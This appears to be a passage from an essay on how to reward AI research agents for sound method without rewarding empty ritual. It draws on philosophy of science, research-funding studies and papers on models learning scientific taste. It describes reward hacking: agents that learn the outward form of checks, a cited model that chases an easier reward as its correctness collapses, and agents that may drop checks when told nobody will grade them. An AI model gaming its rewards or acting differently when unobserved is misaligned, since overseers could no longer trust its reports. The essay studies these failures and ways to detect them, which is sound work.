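The objection that rewarding method can miss insight applies even when researchers follow the steps sincerely. In *Against Method* (1975), the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that scientists have broken every rule of method at some time, and that science progressed because they did. His main example is Galileo's defence of Copernicus, whose theory implied that Mars and Venus should change greatly in brightness during the year, but to the naked eye they changed far less. Galileo relied on the telescope, which supported Copernicus, although he had no adequate theory of how it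 worked and other observers struggled to see what he saw. A judge of method at the time could have marked him down for trusting an unvalidated instrument over naked-eye observation.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, had a different reason for doubting that rules can capture research. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he argued that scientists know more than they can put into words, including which problems are promising. If he's right, an agent or a person with a good hunch can't fully justify it, and a judge who insists on a full justification will reject good hunches along with bad ones.

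Polanyi had experienced this himself. During the First World War he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which conflicted with what physicists then believed about the forces between molecules. Most chemists rejected it for decades, even after new physics removed the main objection in 1930, but later work largely vindicated it. In a 1963 essay on the episode, Polanyi defended the scientists who had rejected him. He thought journals had to turn away most claims that contradicted accepted views, because otherwise worthless papers would overwhelm them, and that this rule was worth having even though it had led to a mistake in his case.

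The usual reply is that finding an idea and testing it are different activities. Hans Reichenbach named them the context of discovery and the context of justification in 1938, and Karl Popper had made a similar distinction a few years earlier. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. Whether or not the story is accurate, chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaved, not because of the dream. So a judge can ignore where an idea came from and apply strict standards only to the test.

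In the honesty experiment, the agent might read a few hundred answers and suspect, without being able to say why, that the changed copy still lies when asked to speak as a fictional character. The judge needn't ask where this suspicion came from. The agent can explore freely, then write a plan, with new questions, that could show the suspicion to be wrong. Leaving the exploration unscored might even make the agent more honest. As Maziarz reports, Rubin and Donkin (2024) argue that researchers who explore openly have less reason to push a result to statistical significance.

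The distinction only partly answers Feyerabend, who thought that strict testing would have eliminated Copernicus's theory before the physics and instruments needed to defend it existed. A new idea often fails its early tests because the tests are poor. If an agent loses reward whenever a hunch fails, it will stop having unusual ones. A process reward in the strict sense avoids this because it rewards a well-run test equally whether the idea is right or wrong. Someone would still have to decide how long to keep working on a failing idea.

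Designing the test also takes some insight, since no rule produces the idea of counting refusals. A judge can reward a good control only if it recognises the control's purpose, and an unfamiliar control may look like a mistake, as AlphaGo's move 37 did at first.

### Can anyone judge the choice of question?

A company with a limited number of processors has to choose which questions its agents pursue, and it needs more than sound method to judge which ones matter. An agent scored only on soundness has a reason to choose small, safe questions that are easy to study well.

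One approach is to judge researchers over a long period and let them choose their own questions. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses scientists rather than projects, funds them for five years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health mostly funds specified projects for shorter periods and is less forgiving at renewal. Compared with similarly accomplished scientists on government grants, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work.

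The institute picks scientists it expects to do well and gives them more money, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its tolerance of failure, although the researchers matched the two groups on their earlier records. More hits and more flops are what we would expect if freedom encourages risk. But the institute does eventually judge results. It can forgive a bad second year because experts will look at the whole record in the fifth, and this works less well when nobody can recognise success even then.

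Another approach is to train a model to predict which research other scientists will value. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. As in the tests of paired plans, a prediction counted only if the model picked correctly with the papers shown in both orders.

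Training raised their best model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. It scored 83.1% on papers published after the training period. Training also helped on pairs matched by author and institution, and on pairs ranked by conference reviewers' scores instead of citations. So the model had learned something fairly general about what scientists like.

They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. For each published paper, the second model wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers instead used an ordinary model that had not learned from citations as the judge, the figure was 73.0%. About three-quarters of the gain over an even split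 therefore came from learning to write ideas that language models in general tend to rate highly.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas, and that citations can miss work whose importance people notice late. Citations also don't track truth. In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that, among papers three large projects had tried to replicate, those that failed had been cited more than those that succeeded. An agent trained to propose citable ideas might therefore learn to propose surprising ones that aren't true. It might also learn to propose what everyone already likes and pass over ideas like Polanyi's theory, which would have done badly on this kind of test in 1920.

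*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses a different record of what scientists value, journal prestige. It reports that frontier models told to apply evaluation criteria perform close to chance at judging social science, rate too much of it favourably and put most work in the middle categories. This suggests that a written rubric is a poor way to judge how valuable a question is, and that a model learns more from a field's past choices. But alignment research has a short record, and its past choices may not be good ones.

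So models can judge the choice of question to some extent, by predicting a community's approval. These predictions are useful for discarding trivial questions but are a bad reward for originality, and a company would probably do better to reserve part of its agents' budget for questions that no judge has ranked. Ríos-García and colleagues cite earlier work showing that machine learning is already narrowing the range of hypotheses that scientists pursue, and agents all rewarded according to one model of good taste would narrow it further.

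### Remedies and their weak points

Most remedies for ritual try to reward the function of a step as well as its presence. The most direct is to ask whether a step would have caught the error it is meant to catch. Software developers do something similar with mutation testing, in which they plant small bugs in a program and see whether its tests catch them. A judge of the honesty experiment could copy 40 of the 500 questions into the training conversations and rerun the agent's check for overlap between the two. If the check still finds no overlap, the agent gets no credit for it, however well the agent's report describes it.

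Planting errors to test the agent's checks works well for steps that exist as code. It's harder to do for a judgement, such as choosing a realistic way to pressure the model, and it covers only the errors that the judge thinks to plant. The agent may also learn to write checks that catch only the errors the judge tends to plant.

A judge can also give credit when an agent departs from a standard step for a good reason. An agent that skips the five repeats because the calculation has no randomness should lose no credit. But reasons are easy to write, and AI judges already mistake detail for rigour and repeat a design's own rationale as if it were evidence. It helps if the agent must state the departure before it sees the results and say what it expects to happen if its reason is wrong. The judge can then check at least part of the reason against what happened.

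Another possibility is to vary the criteria so that the agent can't concentrate on a fixed list, but the developer would have to keep adding new ones to keep the agent uncertain, and that takes expert time. Although Lerner and Tetlock's finding about audiences with unknown views seems to support varying the criteria, training works on averages. If a judge picks ten criteria at random from a pool of 40 for each study, the agent's expected score is its average score on all 40, so over thousands of studies it learns to satisfy the whole pool. This is better than learning ten, but a problem that isn't in the pool still never lowers the agent's score.

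Developers can train the skill that the rubric is supposed to produce by planting known errors in the agent's working files and rewarding it for finding them. For example, they could swap the labels on some of the saved answers, or break the lie-detection program so that it counts refusals as honest. Developers know which errors they planted, so they can check what the agent reports. This makes the reward a small outcome reward inside a process reward. But planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make themselves, and an agent could raise its score by reporting errors everywhere unless false reports lower the reward.

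An agent can also catch an error by luck. A developer can check the agent's reasons, as Ebadian and colleagues did with AI judges, and give credit only when the agent names the fault and explains why it matters. In their tests, weaker models gave the right reason less often. Among the cases each model got right in only one presentation order, Claude Haiku 4.5 named the flaw in about 76%, compared with 92% for Opus 4.6.

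Finally, a developer can keep some outcome reward by mixing in tasks with known answers, as the combined condition in the forecasting tournament did. This can go wrong even when both rewards are legitimate and scored without mistakes. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a small model with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. The reward for short answers was easier to earn, so the model learned to write short answers almost every time. Its total reward kept rising while its correctness collapsed. The paper found the same pattern with other models, tasks and ways of combining rewards.

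In research, an agent can probably earn reward more easily for its method than for correct answers. Suppose its method score rises from 0.5 to 1.0 while its score on questions with known answers falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, it rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so training favours the change. If the developer multiplied the scores instead, the reward would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. The developer can only do this on problems with known answers, and the agent must not be able to tell which problems those are.

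### How ritual would show in an AI researcher

Ríos-García and colleagues found that their agents often gathered evidence and then ignored it, and they argue that developers need to train reasoning itself. In their experiments, the software around a model, which prescribes the format in which it reasons and uses tools, accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's own reasoning ability. They also gave agents the first steps of a successful run to continue from. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, this didn't help until the agent had nearly the whole solution. Training might do more than supplying the form of good reasoning from outside, but a rubric that rewards agents for updating their beliefs could simply produce more sentences about updating.

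A developer can find out by measuring two things during training. One is the rubric score. The other is how often the agent catches errors that the developer has planted in its files, on problems that play no part in the reward. If the rubric score rises and detection stays flat, the agent is learning the form of good method without its function. Here is what the two cases might look like, with invented numbers:

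| | Before training | After training, ritual | After training, real skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Planted errors the agent catches | 40% | 41% | 65% |
| Sound files in which it reports an error | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The third row is needed because an agent that suspects everything would catch more errors without judging any better. With 200 planted errors at each stage, the standard error of the difference between two detection rates is about 5 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 65% would be clear, but the developer could easily miss a rise of 5 points.

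Half of the planted errors should be of kinds that the rubric mentions and half of kinds that it doesn't. An agent that improves only on the first half has learned to look for only the listed kinds of error. The developer also has to keep these errors separate from any that it rewards the agent for finding. Otherwise the agent would be trained to score well on detection, and its detection rate would stop being independent evidence.

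A developer could also usefully test the agent on tasks where a standard step is pointless. If the agent repeats a calculation five times when the result can't vary, or adds a control that could only come out one way, it is following a habit. The developer could then tell the agent that nobody will grade a particular study and see whether it stops running checks, though a capable agent may not believe this.

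The detection rate could stay flat because the agent already caught, say, 95% of the planted errors before training, so the developer should plant errors difficult enough that it misses many at the start. It could also stay flat because the rubric rewards something worthwhile other than catching errors, such as a clearer report. Experts may have preferred the plans of Goel and colleagues' trained planner because its research judgement had improved or because its plans looked more thorough. Asking the planner to find flaws in other people's plans, before and after training, would help show which.
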